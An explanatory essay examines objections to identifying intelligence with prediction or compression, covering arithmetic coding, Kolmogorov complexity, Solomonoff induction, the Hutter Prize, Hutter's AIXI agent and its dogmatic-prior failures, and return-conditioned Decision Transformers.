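# Objections to identifying intelligence with prediction and compression

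## What does it mean to say that intelligence is prediction or compression?

One school of thought in artificial intelligence holds that intelligence is essentially the ability to predict. A good predictor of some data can be used to compress it well, and a good compressor can be used to predict it, so the view is also summarized as "compression is intelligence". Its best-known advocates are Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who has funded a prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia since 2006; Matt Mahoney, a data-compression researcher who wrote the rationale for using that sample; the mathematician Gregory Chaitin; and Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. Critics object that compression leaves out action and goals, doesn't account for the amount of computation required, rewards knowledge of a fixed body of data over speed of learning, and can happen without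 understanding.

Both sides accept the same mathematics but disagree about what follows from it, partly because the word "is" in "intelligence is prediction or compression" can mean at least four different things.

### Predictors and compressors

A predictor is any system that assigns probabilities to what comes next, given what came before. A language model is one: it reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, showed that the best code for symbols with known probabilities spends log₂(1/p) bits on a symbol of probability p. The code length of a whole message is the sum over the symbols that actually occurred:

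L(x₁…xₙ) = Σₜ log₂ 1/p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁)

A symbol to which the predictor gave probability 0.5 takes 1 bit to encode. At probability 0.9 it takes about 0.15 bits, at 0.1 about 3.3, and at 0.01 about 6.6. Confident predictions therefore shorten the encoding when they are right but lengthen it when they are wrong.

Fractions of a bit make sense because arithmetic coding turns the entire message into one number. For a message made of the letters A and B, the coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor gives each letter 0.5 and the first letter is A, the coder keeps the lower half, from 0 to 0.5. If the predictor then gives A 0.9 and the second letter is also A, the coder keeps the lower nine tenths of that, from 0 to 0.45. A third A, again at 0.9, leaves the interval from 0 to 0.405. The width of that interval is 0.5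 × 0.9 × 0.9, the probability of the whole message, and log₂(1/0.405) is 1.3 bits, the sum of the letters' individual lengths, 1 + 0.15 + 0.15. The coder then sends just enough binary digits to specify a range inside the interval. Here it sends 00, which covers the numbers from 0 to 0.25. If the third letter had been B, the interval would have run from 0.405 to 0.45, the ideal length would have been 4.5 bits, and the coder would have sent 01101. A receiver who knows the length of the message runs the same predictor, sees which part of the interval the number falls in, writes down that letter and repeats.

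*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) puts the overhead from rounding at less than two bits for the whole message, given exact arithmetic. It also explains how to turn a compressor into a predictor. One compresses the text so far with each candidate continuation in turn, and halves a continuation's probability for every bit it adds to the file. If one letter adds 3 bits and another adds 7, the first is 2⁴ = 16 times as probable. Delétang and colleagues used this method with gzip, an ordinary file compressor, to complete half-finished images, and the results were much noisier than a language model's. They also caution that a good compression rate doesn't guarantee good generated samples, because small errors accumulate when a system continues from its own output.

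Language models are usually trained to minimize cross-entropy loss, which is the same quantity as average code length. A base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict text, is therefore trained as a compressor.

### The shortest description

In the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest Frequently Asked Questions & Answers*, Hutter connects prediction with discovery through the example of 1,000 digits that begin 14159 and end 01989. A person who sees no pattern in them can neither predict the next digit nor compress the sequence, which takes about 3,300 bits to store (log₂ 10, or about 3.3, per digit). Recognising the digits as the first 1,000 decimals of π makes both possible, because a short program can print them and as many more as anyone wants.

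The general notion behind the example is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x, with no limit on running time. Changing the programming language alters K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) gives a short proof that no program can compute K for every string. If one could, another short program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is at least 10,000 bits. But that second program would be far shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string's complexity would be below 10,000 bits too, which is a contradiction. In practice, one can only lower the estimate of K by finding better compressions, without ever knowing whether it has reached the true value. Most strings have no short description at all.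 There are too few shorter files to represent all the longer ones, so fewer than one file in 250 can shrink by even a single byte. Compression works on text, images and planetary records because they contain regularities.

A practical version allows for data that are partly random. Pick a probabilistic model M of the data X, write the model down, and then code the data with the model's probabilities. The total is

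L(M) + log₂ 1/P(X | M)

and the minimum description length rule (MDL) is to choose the model that makes this total smallest. Suppose X is a record of 1,000 coin flips, 900 of them heads. A model on which the coin is fair takes almost nothing to state, but the flips then cost 1,000 bits. A model on which heads has probability 0.9 brings the flips down to 469 bits, and stating the proportion takes about 10 more. One could also choose a "model" that simply lists the flips. The data then cost nothing and the model costs 1,000 bits, so memorising has gained nothing. The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program for the same reason: otherwise a contestant could hide the whole of the text inside it.

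The sequential, or prequential, code does not send a separate model. The predictor codes the first item untrained, learns from it, codes the second, and so on. The receiver can repeat the same learning, so only the learning program has to accompany the coded data. For the coin, a predictor that sets the chance of heads at (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2) needs about 474 bits in total, regardless of the order of the flips, and the sender never has to state the bias. The predictor's poor early guesses add to the code length. Sequential coding matters for neural networks because their billions of trained parameters would make a two-part code very long but need not appear in a sequential one. The length of a sequential code reflects both how quickly a predictor learns and how much it knows by the end.

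Ray Solomonoff proposed the ideal predictor of this sequential kind in 1964. The Solomonoff mixture averages the predictions of every predictor q that anyone could program, with a weight that halves for each bit of the program's length ℓ(q):

S(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x)

A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so S(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x) for every q. Taking logarithms gives

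log₂ 1/S(x) ≤ log₂ 1/q(x) + ℓ(q)

So on data of any length, the mixture never uses more than ℓ(q) bits beyond what q would use. If the data come from a computable source μ, we can take q to be μ. The mixture's expected total excess over a predictor that knows the true probabilities is then at most K(μ), the length of the shortest program for μ. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, this is at most 1,000 bits, whether the sequence has a million symbols or a billion. For binary data, a standard inequality turns this bound into a limit on errors in the predicted probabilities. The squared differences between the mixture's probability and the true one, summed over all steps, have an expected total of at most 0.35 · K(μ). Since this total is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero.

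This is a strong theorem about learning, and the proponents are right to rely on it. But the mixture, like K, is uncomputable, and the theorem doesn't address choice, because the data don't depend on what the predictor does.

### Four claims under one slogan

The strongest reading of the slogan is an identity claim, that compressing and being intelligent are the same property. A weaker reading is the sufficiency claim that anything which compresses well enough will be intelligent, even if the two differ in kind. The necessity claim is that anything intelligent must compress, whatever else it does. The measurement claim is that compressed size ranks systems by their intelligence, even if compression is not itself intelligence.

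Different evidence bears on each of the four claims. A single excellent compressor that wasn't intelligent would refute both identity and sufficiency, but not necessity. An intelligent system that predicted badly would refute necessity. The measurement claim is statistical, so it can hold among systems of one type and fail among others, and it can be true even if the other three claims are false.

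Hutter's considered position is that compression is necessary for intelligence and can be used to measure it. In the Hutter Prize FAQ, he defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and names compression and utility maximisation as two key concepts for formalising it. His ideal agent, AIXI, combines the Solomonoff mixture with planning for reward. He is less careful when he writes in the same FAQ that "Lossless compression implies AI", which on its face claims that compression is sufficient. But when he directly addresses whether compression suffices for artificial general intelligence, his answer also includes decision theory. He is confident that compression ratios "can be regarded as intelligence measures", and the contest's main page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, contrasts the slippery concept of intelligence with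 file sizes, which "are hard numbers". Even there, he says only that a better compressor "likely has to be smart(er)".

Mahoney claims more in his headings than he argues for. Under the heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence", he credits Hutter with a proof that finding an agent's optimal behaviour is equivalent to compressing its observations. James Bowery (2006) posted the passage to the newsgroup comp.ai under the same title, and another participant, David Kinny, objected that Hutter's paper of 2000 never mentions compression. Kinny granted that an exact model of the probabilities would let an agent both maximise reward and compress optimally, which is a much weaker claim than equivalence. Mahoney replied that the prize served only the "lesser goal of language modeling".

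Mahoney's own argument is about text, and it aims to show that prediction is sufficient for intelligence as measured by the Turing test. Suppose that human speakers share a probability distribution P over strings of text, and that a machine can compute P exactly. For any question q and answer a, the machine can then calculate P(a | q) = P(qa)/P(q) and draw its answers from that distribution. Its answers will have the same distribution as a human's, so a judge cannot tell them apart. Differences between individual humans, or lapses by the judge, only help the machine. The reasoning is sound for a perfect model of P, but it doesn't establish how much intelligence is gained from better compression when the model is imperfect, as all real models are. Mahoney seems aware of this, since he answers the question of whether his benchmark will lead to AI with "That is not known." He also concedes that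 people, who are intelligent, compress text badly, because assigning exact codes takes a repeatable calculation and neurons are noisy. So the claim that intelligence requires prediction or compression can only be about implicit prediction, such as the ability to recognize which of two phrases is more likely. It would be false of literal compression.

Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, identifies compression with comprehension rather than with intelligence, and treats a theory as a program for calculating observations. Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, adds that how far a theory compresses the facts measures how well we understand them. The idea goes back to Leibniz. Some equation passes through any finite set of points, but if the points are random, the equation will be as complicated as they are. A theory therefore explains its data only to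 the extent that it is smaller than the data. None of this concerns agents, goals or behaviour. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, criticise the thesis even as an account of understanding. They imagine a stenographer who copies the astronomer Tycho Brahe's planetary records into shorthand. This shortens the records without improving anyone's understanding of the planets, whereas Kepler's three laws compressed the same records and did bring understanding. Chaitin could answer that shorthand compresses the records only a little and Kepler's laws compress them a great deal, so the difference is one of degree. The mathematics does not settle whether a difference of degree is enough to account for understanding.

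Sutskever uses compression to explain why unsupervised learning works. In a 2023 talk, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*, he asks why training a network to predict raw data should improve its performance on other tasks. Let X be unlabelled data and Y the data of another task. A good compressor should need no more bits to compress X and Y together than to compress them separately, and any bits it saves come from structure that they share. The ideal compressor finds the shortest program that outputs the data. It can simulate any other compressor by adding that compressor's program to its own output, so no other compressor could use X to shorten Y by much more than it does. Sutskever suggests that large neural networks approximate this ideal, since training them is a kind of search through small programs. As evidence he cites OpenAI's 2020 work on predicting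 the next pixel of an image, in which better prediction by the network allowed a simple classifier to sort images more accurately from the network's internal activity. He also admits that the behaviour of the GPT language models can be explained without the theory.

Sutskever's best-known claim is bolder. In the March 2023 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) well requires understanding "the underlying reality" that produced it. This implies that predicting well is sufficient for understanding, and he has illustrated the claim with a detective story whose last line names the culprit. In the same interview, however, he thought it quite likely that the existing paradigm would not be the final form of general intelligence. So of the four men, only Mahoney explicitly equates prediction or compression with general intelligence,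 and his argument applies to an ideal model of text.

### The evidence that made the claim popular

Two papers have used large language models to quantify this old idea. Delétang and colleagues combined Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, with arithmetic coding to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. It reduced the text to 8.3 per cent of its original size, compared with 32.3 for gzip. Although it was trained mainly on text, it also reduced the images to 48.0 per cent and the speech to 21.0 (the abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4), better than the specialised formats PNG, at 58.5, and FLAC, at 30.3. These figures exclude the size of the model. With its parameters included, the compressed files are about 14,000 per cent of the size of the originals. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models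 on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured how many bits per character each model used to compress recent text that it was unlikely to have seen, and found a correlation of −0.93 with its average benchmark score. Models that used fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was nearly linear.

Huang and colleagues' result supports the measurement claim but provides little evidence about the other three. All the models were well-trained base models, and compression and test scores may both improve simply because a model is larger or trained on more data. The correlation also depended on the choice of text, and weakened markedly when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or general knowledge scores with compression of code. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had apparently seen benchmark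 questions in training. The Qwen models' scores were higher than their compression predicted.

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) tested code models on several programming languages and tasks and found a logarithmic relationship, so the linear one that Huang and colleagues found does not hold generally. The Hutter Prize has also drawn criticism as a measure. Its record, set in September 2024, is 110.8 million bytes for a billion bytes of Wikipedia, or 0.89 bits per character. That is within the range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits that Shannon estimated for English by having people guess a text letter by letter. The comparison is rough, since Wikipedia's markup is easier to compress than prose, and Hutter can reply that human level may be as low as 75 million bytes. But the record-holder is a specialised archiver, and the language models that can converse and write programs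 are far too large to enter. *Hutter Prize*, an essay on Gwern Branwen's website, calls the contest "impeccable in theory, but marooned on the wrong side of the scaling laws". Sutskever's position has also changed. In a second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, in November 2025, he said that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", although a fifteen-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of their data.

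The objections start from what the theorems leave out. A predictor has no goals and makes no choices, the ideal predictor needs unlimited time, and a system can compress a fixed corpus very well yet still be slow to learn a new task. Some critics add that a system can predict well without understanding or a model of cause and effect.

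## How does Hutter get from the best compressor to the best action?

Hutter agrees that a predictor alone does nothing. In the FAQ of his Human Knowledge Compression Contest (the Hutter Prize), he argues from compression to intelligence in three steps. First, better compression means better prediction. Second, predicting one's environment well "is key for being able to act well". Third, sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions whose consequences unfold over time, turns the predictions into the best action. The coding theorems establish the first step, but the third relies on decision theory, a separate theory that does not depend on compression.

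Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, names seven people whose ideas a universal agent needs: Ockham, Epicurus, Turing, Bayes, Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Bellman. The ideas of the first six help to build the predictor, and only those of the mathematician Richard Bellman concern action. His method finds the best sequence of decisions by reasoning backwards from the end.

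### The AIXI formula

In each cycle k, Hutter's agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. In chess, the reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each possible history of actions, observations and rewards. The best policy has the highest expected total reward up to cycle m, the end of the agent's life.

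Suppose first that the agent knows the probability p of each response. The action-value of an action a after a history h is the total reward expected from taking it and acting as well as possible afterwards:

Q(h, a) = Σ p(o, r | h, a) · [r + max Q(h′, a′)]

The sum runs over every possible observation and reward, h′ is the history with the new cycle added, and the maximum is over the next action a′. All action-values are zero after cycle m, so one can calculate them for the last cycle and work back to the present. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax, because it averages over what the environment may do and maximises over what the agent may do. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hutter derives it from the standard theory of chess. A chess player assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, but the environment is usually not an adversary, so expectimax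 averages over its possible responses instead of assuming the worst one.

The averages and maxima have to alternate in the order of events so that each action can depend on what the agent has already seen. Suppose an agent looks at a tossed coin in the first cycle and bets on it in the second, winning 1 if it is right. With alternation, its expected reward is 1, because it can bet on the side it saw. If it had to fix both actions in advance, its expected reward would be only 0.5.

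In reality the agent doesn't know p. AIXI uses the Solomonoff mixture in its place, and the whole agent then fits on one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after each "max" or "Σ" show what it ranges over, and "arg max" gives the action that achieves the maximum. The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, and q is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards, so each q is a complete hypothesis about the environment. The last sum adds up the Solomonoff mixture's weights, 2^(−ℓ(q)), for all programs that reproduce the past exactly and would also produce the future under consideration. AIXI learns only by dropping programs that the history contradicts. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future. The alternating maxima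 and sums are expectimax, and m sets the horizon, the number of steps the agent looks ahead.

Compression enters through the last sum. Everything to its left is planning, which means choosing an action by comparing the predicted consequences of the alternatives. Hutter's article describes universal learning and stochastic planning as the agent's two key elements, much as the FAQ names compression and utility maximisation. Critics who object that compression leaves out action and goals are therefore repeating a distinction that Hutter himself made. Their objection is stronger against Mahoney's heading "Compression is Equivalent to General Intelligence" and Hutter's remark that lossless compression implies AI. In the interview, Hutter said that he sees no difference between compression, understanding and prediction, but also that "prediction is not all we want to do".

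### One predictor, opposite choices

A machine with two levers shows how much the left-hand side of the formula contributes. Lever L pays 1. Lever R pays 0, but the next pull of either lever then pays 3 and has no other effect. A player who knows these rules predicts every payment with certainty, so the code length of the payments is zero bits whatever the player does.

| Horizon | Value of pulling L first | Value of pulling R first | Choice |
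|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 0 | L |
| Two steps | 2 (L, then L again) | 3 | R |

Over 100 steps the first player collects 100 and the second 150, even though both use the same predictor. Changing the goal also reverses the choice. The machine's owner, who wants to pay out as little as possible over two steps, would pull L and then R, for a total of 1. A better predictor couldn't show which of these people is acting correctly, because they already agree about every consequence.

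Legg and Hutter (2007) use a playground slide as a similar example in *Universal Intelligence*. An agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down for a reward sixteen times what it would get for resting in that cycle. An agent that learns from experience but maximises only the next reward stays at the bottom, except for the one move in ten that it makes at random. Maximising the sum of the next two expected rewards is enough to make it climb.

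Legg and Hutter observe that any fixed horizon is too short for some problem. Five steps, for example, are enough for noughts and crosses but too few for chess. An infinite horizon can fail too. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) gives the example of an agent that earns l days of holiday for every √l consecutive days of work, and is rewarded only for the holidays. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would give it only about 73 days of rest. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before taking its holiday. An agent that expects to live forever therefore never takes one and gets no reward, even if it knows the environment perfectly. In 2003 Hutter called the horizon the only significant arbitrariness in his model. He has considered letting it grow in proportion to the agent's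 age as one remedy.

### Actions that the agent has not tried

The levers were easy because the player knew the rules. A player who doesn't know them and has only ever pulled L has a record of all 1s. Almost any compressor will shrink that record to nearly nothing, but it contains no information about R. Someone predicting the weather or the next word of a text doesn't have this problem, because the data arrive whatever the forecast and every new item tests all the hypotheses. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. To learn what other actions would do, it has to explore, which means giving up reward it could have had.

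The guarantee for passive prediction, which limits the Solomonoff mixture's total error, depends on this difference. Hutter showed in 2003 that no agent can have a comparable guarantee about its rewards. In one of his examples, only one of N actions gives a reward, and it always does. If N is 2²⁰, about a million, it takes roughly 20 bits to specify the right action. For a passive source of that complexity, the mixture's total squared error would be at most 0.35 × 20, or about 7. The agent, however, may have to try more than a million actions to find the right one, because each failure rules out only one candidate. In his other example, the first action leads irreversibly to "heaven", where the agent always gets the maximum reward, or to "hell", where it gets none, and the agent can't tell in advance which action leads where. The two possible versions of this environment both have very short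 descriptions, but no agent can do well in both. Hutter says, fairly, that AIXI can't be blamed for failing where every agent must fail.

Hutter still expected AIXI to be optimal in some suitably weakened sense. He had proved that its predictions converge to the truth for the actions it actually takes, but he recognised that good decisions also require correct predictions for the alternatives. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this gap can make AIXI fail. They studied the prior, which is the set of weights the agent gives to programs before it has any data. These weights depend on the programming language, or more exactly on the choice of universal machine U. For prediction, this choice changes code lengths by at most a constant, but Leike and Hutter showed that no similar guarantee protects AIXI from a bad choice of U.

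Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts from any computable policy and any ordinary universal mixture. It adds an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture while the agent follows the policy, but permanently stops giving reward once the agent departs from it. The new prior gives this no-reward environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. As long as the agent follows the policy, both components make the same predictions, so no observation can change their relative weight and the no-reward environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε).

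Suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.2 each time and lever B gives 0.9, on a scale where the best possible average reward is 1. Let the policy be "always pull A" and let ε be 0.1. The agent then believes with probability 0.91 that pulling B would end all future reward. Even if B led to the maximum reward in the remaining cases, the expected value of trying it would be at most 0.09. Pulling A is worth 0.2, so A is always the best choice given what the agent believes, and it never learns that B is better.

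The dogmatic prior barely increases code length. On everything this agent ever observes, the dogmatic mixture assigns (1 + ε)/2 times the probability that the ordinary mixture does, so its code is 0.86 bits longer over the agent's entire life. If someone forced the agent to pull B once, the result would refute the belief, and the total excess would still never exceed log₂(2/ε), or 4.3 bits. Two predictors can therefore differ by less than one bit on a record of any length, even though one supports good decisions and the other keeps the agent making a bad one, so measuring code length on the agent's own record would not reveal the problem.

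Leike and Hutter's most awkward example for the compression thesis is itself a prediction task. The agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly, and the policy built into the prior guesses only every third bit correctly. AIXI with this prior follows the policy and averages a third of a point per bit, while random guessing would average half. AIXI fails because it plans ahead and expects to be punished later for departing from the policy. With a horizon of one step, it ignores later punishments and succeeds.

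One could reply that nobody would choose such a prior. Leike and Hutter also regard the machine behind it as unnatural, but they report that attempts to define a natural machine have failed. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine only moves the problem to the choice of the standard. The problem does disappear in environments where the agent can always return to any state, provided that its horizon grows without limit. Hutter doesn't think the real world is like this. In his Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he pointed out that a second's inattention while driving can ruin the rest of a person's life. He also described exploration as "directly baked in" to AIXI, a product of Bayesian learning and long-term planning. That is true in his example of a simple medical trial, where a doctor with reasonable initial beliefs divides patients between two treatments. But the 2015 theorem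 shows that the amount of exploration depends on the initial beliefs and can be zero.

Adding explicit exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts how the dogmatic prior refuted the conjecture that AIXI always converges to optimal behaviour, and recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy. In Thompson sampling, the agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. BayesExp, an earlier remedy that Leike and Hutter discuss, approaches the best achievable reward on average, whatever the universal machine. But it does so by taking exploratory actions that the agent expects to be dangerous or to lose a lot of reward. An agent can even meet this standard by falling into a trap, where every action is optimal because none makes any difference. The predictor doesn't determine how much risk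 to accept for the sake of knowledge.

### A measure that scores reward

Hutter's formal definition of intelligence also gives action the last word. He and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, define the universal intelligence of a policy π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is policy π's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. Complexity thus determines how much each environment counts, but the agent's score in each environment is its expected reward. The formula does not include the code length that the agent achieves on its observations.

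An agent can succeed without predicting well. Legg and Hutter describe an environment that is too complex for the agent to predict but always gives the maximum reward, so even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. They also raise the agency objection when they ask whether a library is intelligent because it contains a great deal of knowledge. They answer that knowledge counts only if an agent can use it effectively for some purpose.

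AIXI achieves the highest possible score by construction. The lowest score goes to what Leike and Hutter call its twin sister, which uses the same mixture to minimise reward. The best and worst agents on Hutter's own scale therefore contain the same predictor, so a compression test of that predictor couldn't distinguish them. This refutes the identity claim for anyone who accepts the measure. Their paper also presents a difficulty for the claim that intelligence requires prediction. Rewards in the distant future add little to the score, so a table of AIXI's actions for the first k steps can score as close to the maximum as one likes if k is large enough, without predicting anything. A proponent can reasonably reply that somebody needed a predictor to fill in the table, which would be impossibly large in practice. That reply makes prediction necessary for acquiring abilities, but the finished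 system can still work without a predictor.

One weakness of the measure is that its ranking depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI built with one machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another, and that for some choice of machine, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy. An older argument for AIXI was that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter also show that this is true of every policy, because for any policy and rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival. The measure is also less practical than file size. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the definition is purely theoretical and cannot be used to evaluate real agents directly.

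### Is planning only computation?

A defender of the compression thesis can accept the formula and still call planning mere computation. Once the agent has the probabilities, the reward and the horizon, expectimax determines the best action without further facts about the world. Planning is even easier than prediction in one respect, because a program can carry out expectimax exactly when the horizon is finite and the probabilities are computable, but no program can compute the Solomonoff mixture. Hutter described planning in the interview as "computable, but intractable", since the number of futures grows exponentially with the horizon.

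The reply is right that everything the agent has learned about the world is in its predictor, but it would exclude too much from intelligence. A beginner who has read the rules of chess, which fit on a page, can predict the position after any legal move with certainty. A grandmaster differs from the beginner largely in the ability to find good moves, which the defender would have to dismiss as computation. (The amount of computation needed is a separate objection to the thesis.) The same reasoning would dismiss prediction as well, because the Solomonoff mixture is also just the output of a formula, though one that nobody can evaluate.

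The reply also depends on things that a good compressor doesn't supply. It needs a reward and a horizon, and the lever players show that neither follows from the predictions, although some researchers suspect that a sufficiently good predictor would acquire goals of its own. It also needs correct probabilities for actions that nobody has taken, which a short encoding of the past doesn't guarantee. These points count against the sufficiency claim, but they don't rule out a system that plans by predicting. Hutter mentioned one such system in the interview, a variant of AIXI that also predicts its own future actions.

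## Can a sequence predictor be turned into an agent by conditioning or planning?

A record of what a person saw, what they did and what reward they received is a sequence, and a predictor can learn to continue it like any other. If the continuation includes the next action, a machine can carry out that action without Hutter's expectimax. If this worked in general, it would greatly strengthen the compression thesis, because a good enough predictor would need almost nothing else to act well.

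### Asking for a high return

A machine that copies average behaviour gets average results, so Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, tried to do better by including the outcome in the sequence. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recorded play in which each action was paired with its return, the total reward the player went on to collect. To use the network, one enters a high return as if it were already known and carries out the action the network predicts. Although the network doesn't estimate action-values or search through possible futures, it matched or beat the best model-free methods for learning from fixed records (those that don't learn a model of the environment) on Atari games, the simulated control tasks of OpenAI Gym and a task called Key-to-Door.

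Bayes' rule shows what such a network learns:

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

P(a | s) is how often the recorded players took action a in state s, and g is the requested return. An action becomes more probable the more often it led to exactly that return.

The action most associated with a high return may owe that return to luck. Suppose that a safe action always pays 5, while a gamble pays 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, and that the recorded players chose each equally often. Every record with a payment of 20 contains the gamble, so a network trained on these records and conditioned on a payment of 20 will always gamble. It will earn 2 on average, although the safe action would have earned it 5. More data would not correct this, since the network is already accurate in predicting that players who got 20 had gambled.

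Here one could ask for 5 instead, if one knew that this was the best achievable average. But asking for the best achievable average can also fail. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a game in which one action always scores 1 and another, a gamble, scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third of the records with a return of 1 contain the gamble, so a network asked for 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives a case where no request works. Suppose a good action wins 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 10 per cent, but the recorded players chose the good one only one time in ten. Then 9 per cent of all records are wins with the good action (0.1 × 0.9) and 9 per cent are wins with the bad one (0.9 × 0.1),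 so a network asked for a win picks each action half the time.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove when the method does work. Suppose that each step of the environment departs from its usual result with probability at most ε, that a share α of the records achieves the requested return, and that the request falls as rewards come in. Over H steps, with at most 1 unit of reward per step, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

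ε(1/α + 2)H²

In a deterministic world ε is zero, so conditioning on the best possible return produces the best possible behaviour, as long as the records include examples of it. Atari games and simulated locomotion are nearly deterministic, and Paster and colleagues argue that this is why the problem had not shown up on the standard benchmarks.

The condition on the records is hard to meet. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, only the recorded players' choices are random. The first move leads to one of two rooms. In the better room each correct step earns a reward of 1, but the players took the correct step only one time in ten. In the worse room a correct step earns 0.5, and they took it half the time. A wrong step ends the rewards in either room. Any moderate total is more common among players who chose the worse room, so the network's training records must include a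 total that only the better room can produce. With 20 steps, such a total occurs less than once in ten billion records. A method that calculates action-values backwards, as Bellman did, only needs each individual step to appear somewhere in the records.

Working with whole records also makes it hard to combine the good parts of different records. If one player walked from A to B and then got lost, and another walked from C to B and found the prize, a planner can find a route from A to the prize. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return conditioning can't do this "stitching" in general, even with unlimited data. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still calls this inability the central limitation of Decision Transformers, and covers two variants, QDT and Elastic DT, that address it.

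Paster and colleagues repair the luck problem by conditioning on an average. Their method, ESPER, sorts the records into clusters and labels each record with its cluster's mean return. In the example above, all the gambles would carry the label 2 and all the safe choices the label 5, so the highest request available would select the safe action. The difficult part is to stop the clusters from separating lucky gambles from unlucky ones. ESPER trains one network to assign the clusters and another to predict the environment's next state, and penalises any clustering that helps the second network. Paster and colleagues prove that this is the right test: an agent of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that the goal was achieved would not change one's predictions of how the environment responds. They tested ESPER on three games with random elements, with scores scaled so that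 1.0 is the best possible average:

| Game | Conditioning on return | CQL (learns action-values) | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

So conditioning can beat a method built on action-values when the condition is an expected return. Plain return conditioning also did better than CQL at Connect Four, which shows that the luck problem is more serious in some settings than in others.

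### Taking one's own choice as evidence

The user chose to request 20, but the network treats the request as a fact about how the game went. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), by a DeepMind team that included Hutter and Legg, identifies the same error in predictors that condition on their own past actions. Its example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor trained on records of the expert, without access to what the expert knew, learns that the expert is equally likely to open either box and that the opened box always contains the prize. Both predictions are correct as long as the expert is choosing.

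Now the machine imitates the expert. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks a box at random from its own predictions. It then adds the choice to its history and predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, whichever box it picked. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. If θ is the location of the prize and a is the chosen box, the machine has calculated

P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ)

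The factor P(a | θ) is the expert's tendency to choose the box with the prize. It makes an expert's choice evidence about θ, but the machine's choice didn't depend on θ. The remedy is to treat the machine's action as an intervention, written do(a), and leave that factor out. The probability that the box holds the prize then stays at one half until the machine looks inside.

The error can grow over many steps. Ortega and colleagues modelled a noisy expert who plays a machine with five levers, pulling the best one 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The best lever pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. If an imitator conditions on its own pulls, pulling lever 3 multiplies the odds that lever 3 is the best, relative to any other lever, by six (0.6/0.1). A failure to pay then divides those odds by three (0.25/0.75), so pulling lever 3 and getting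 nothing doubles them. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, this imitator settled on a wrong lever. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions moved between levers at first but favoured the best one by the end of all three runs. This corrected rule is Thompson sampling, one of the remedies for AIXI's dogmatic prior.

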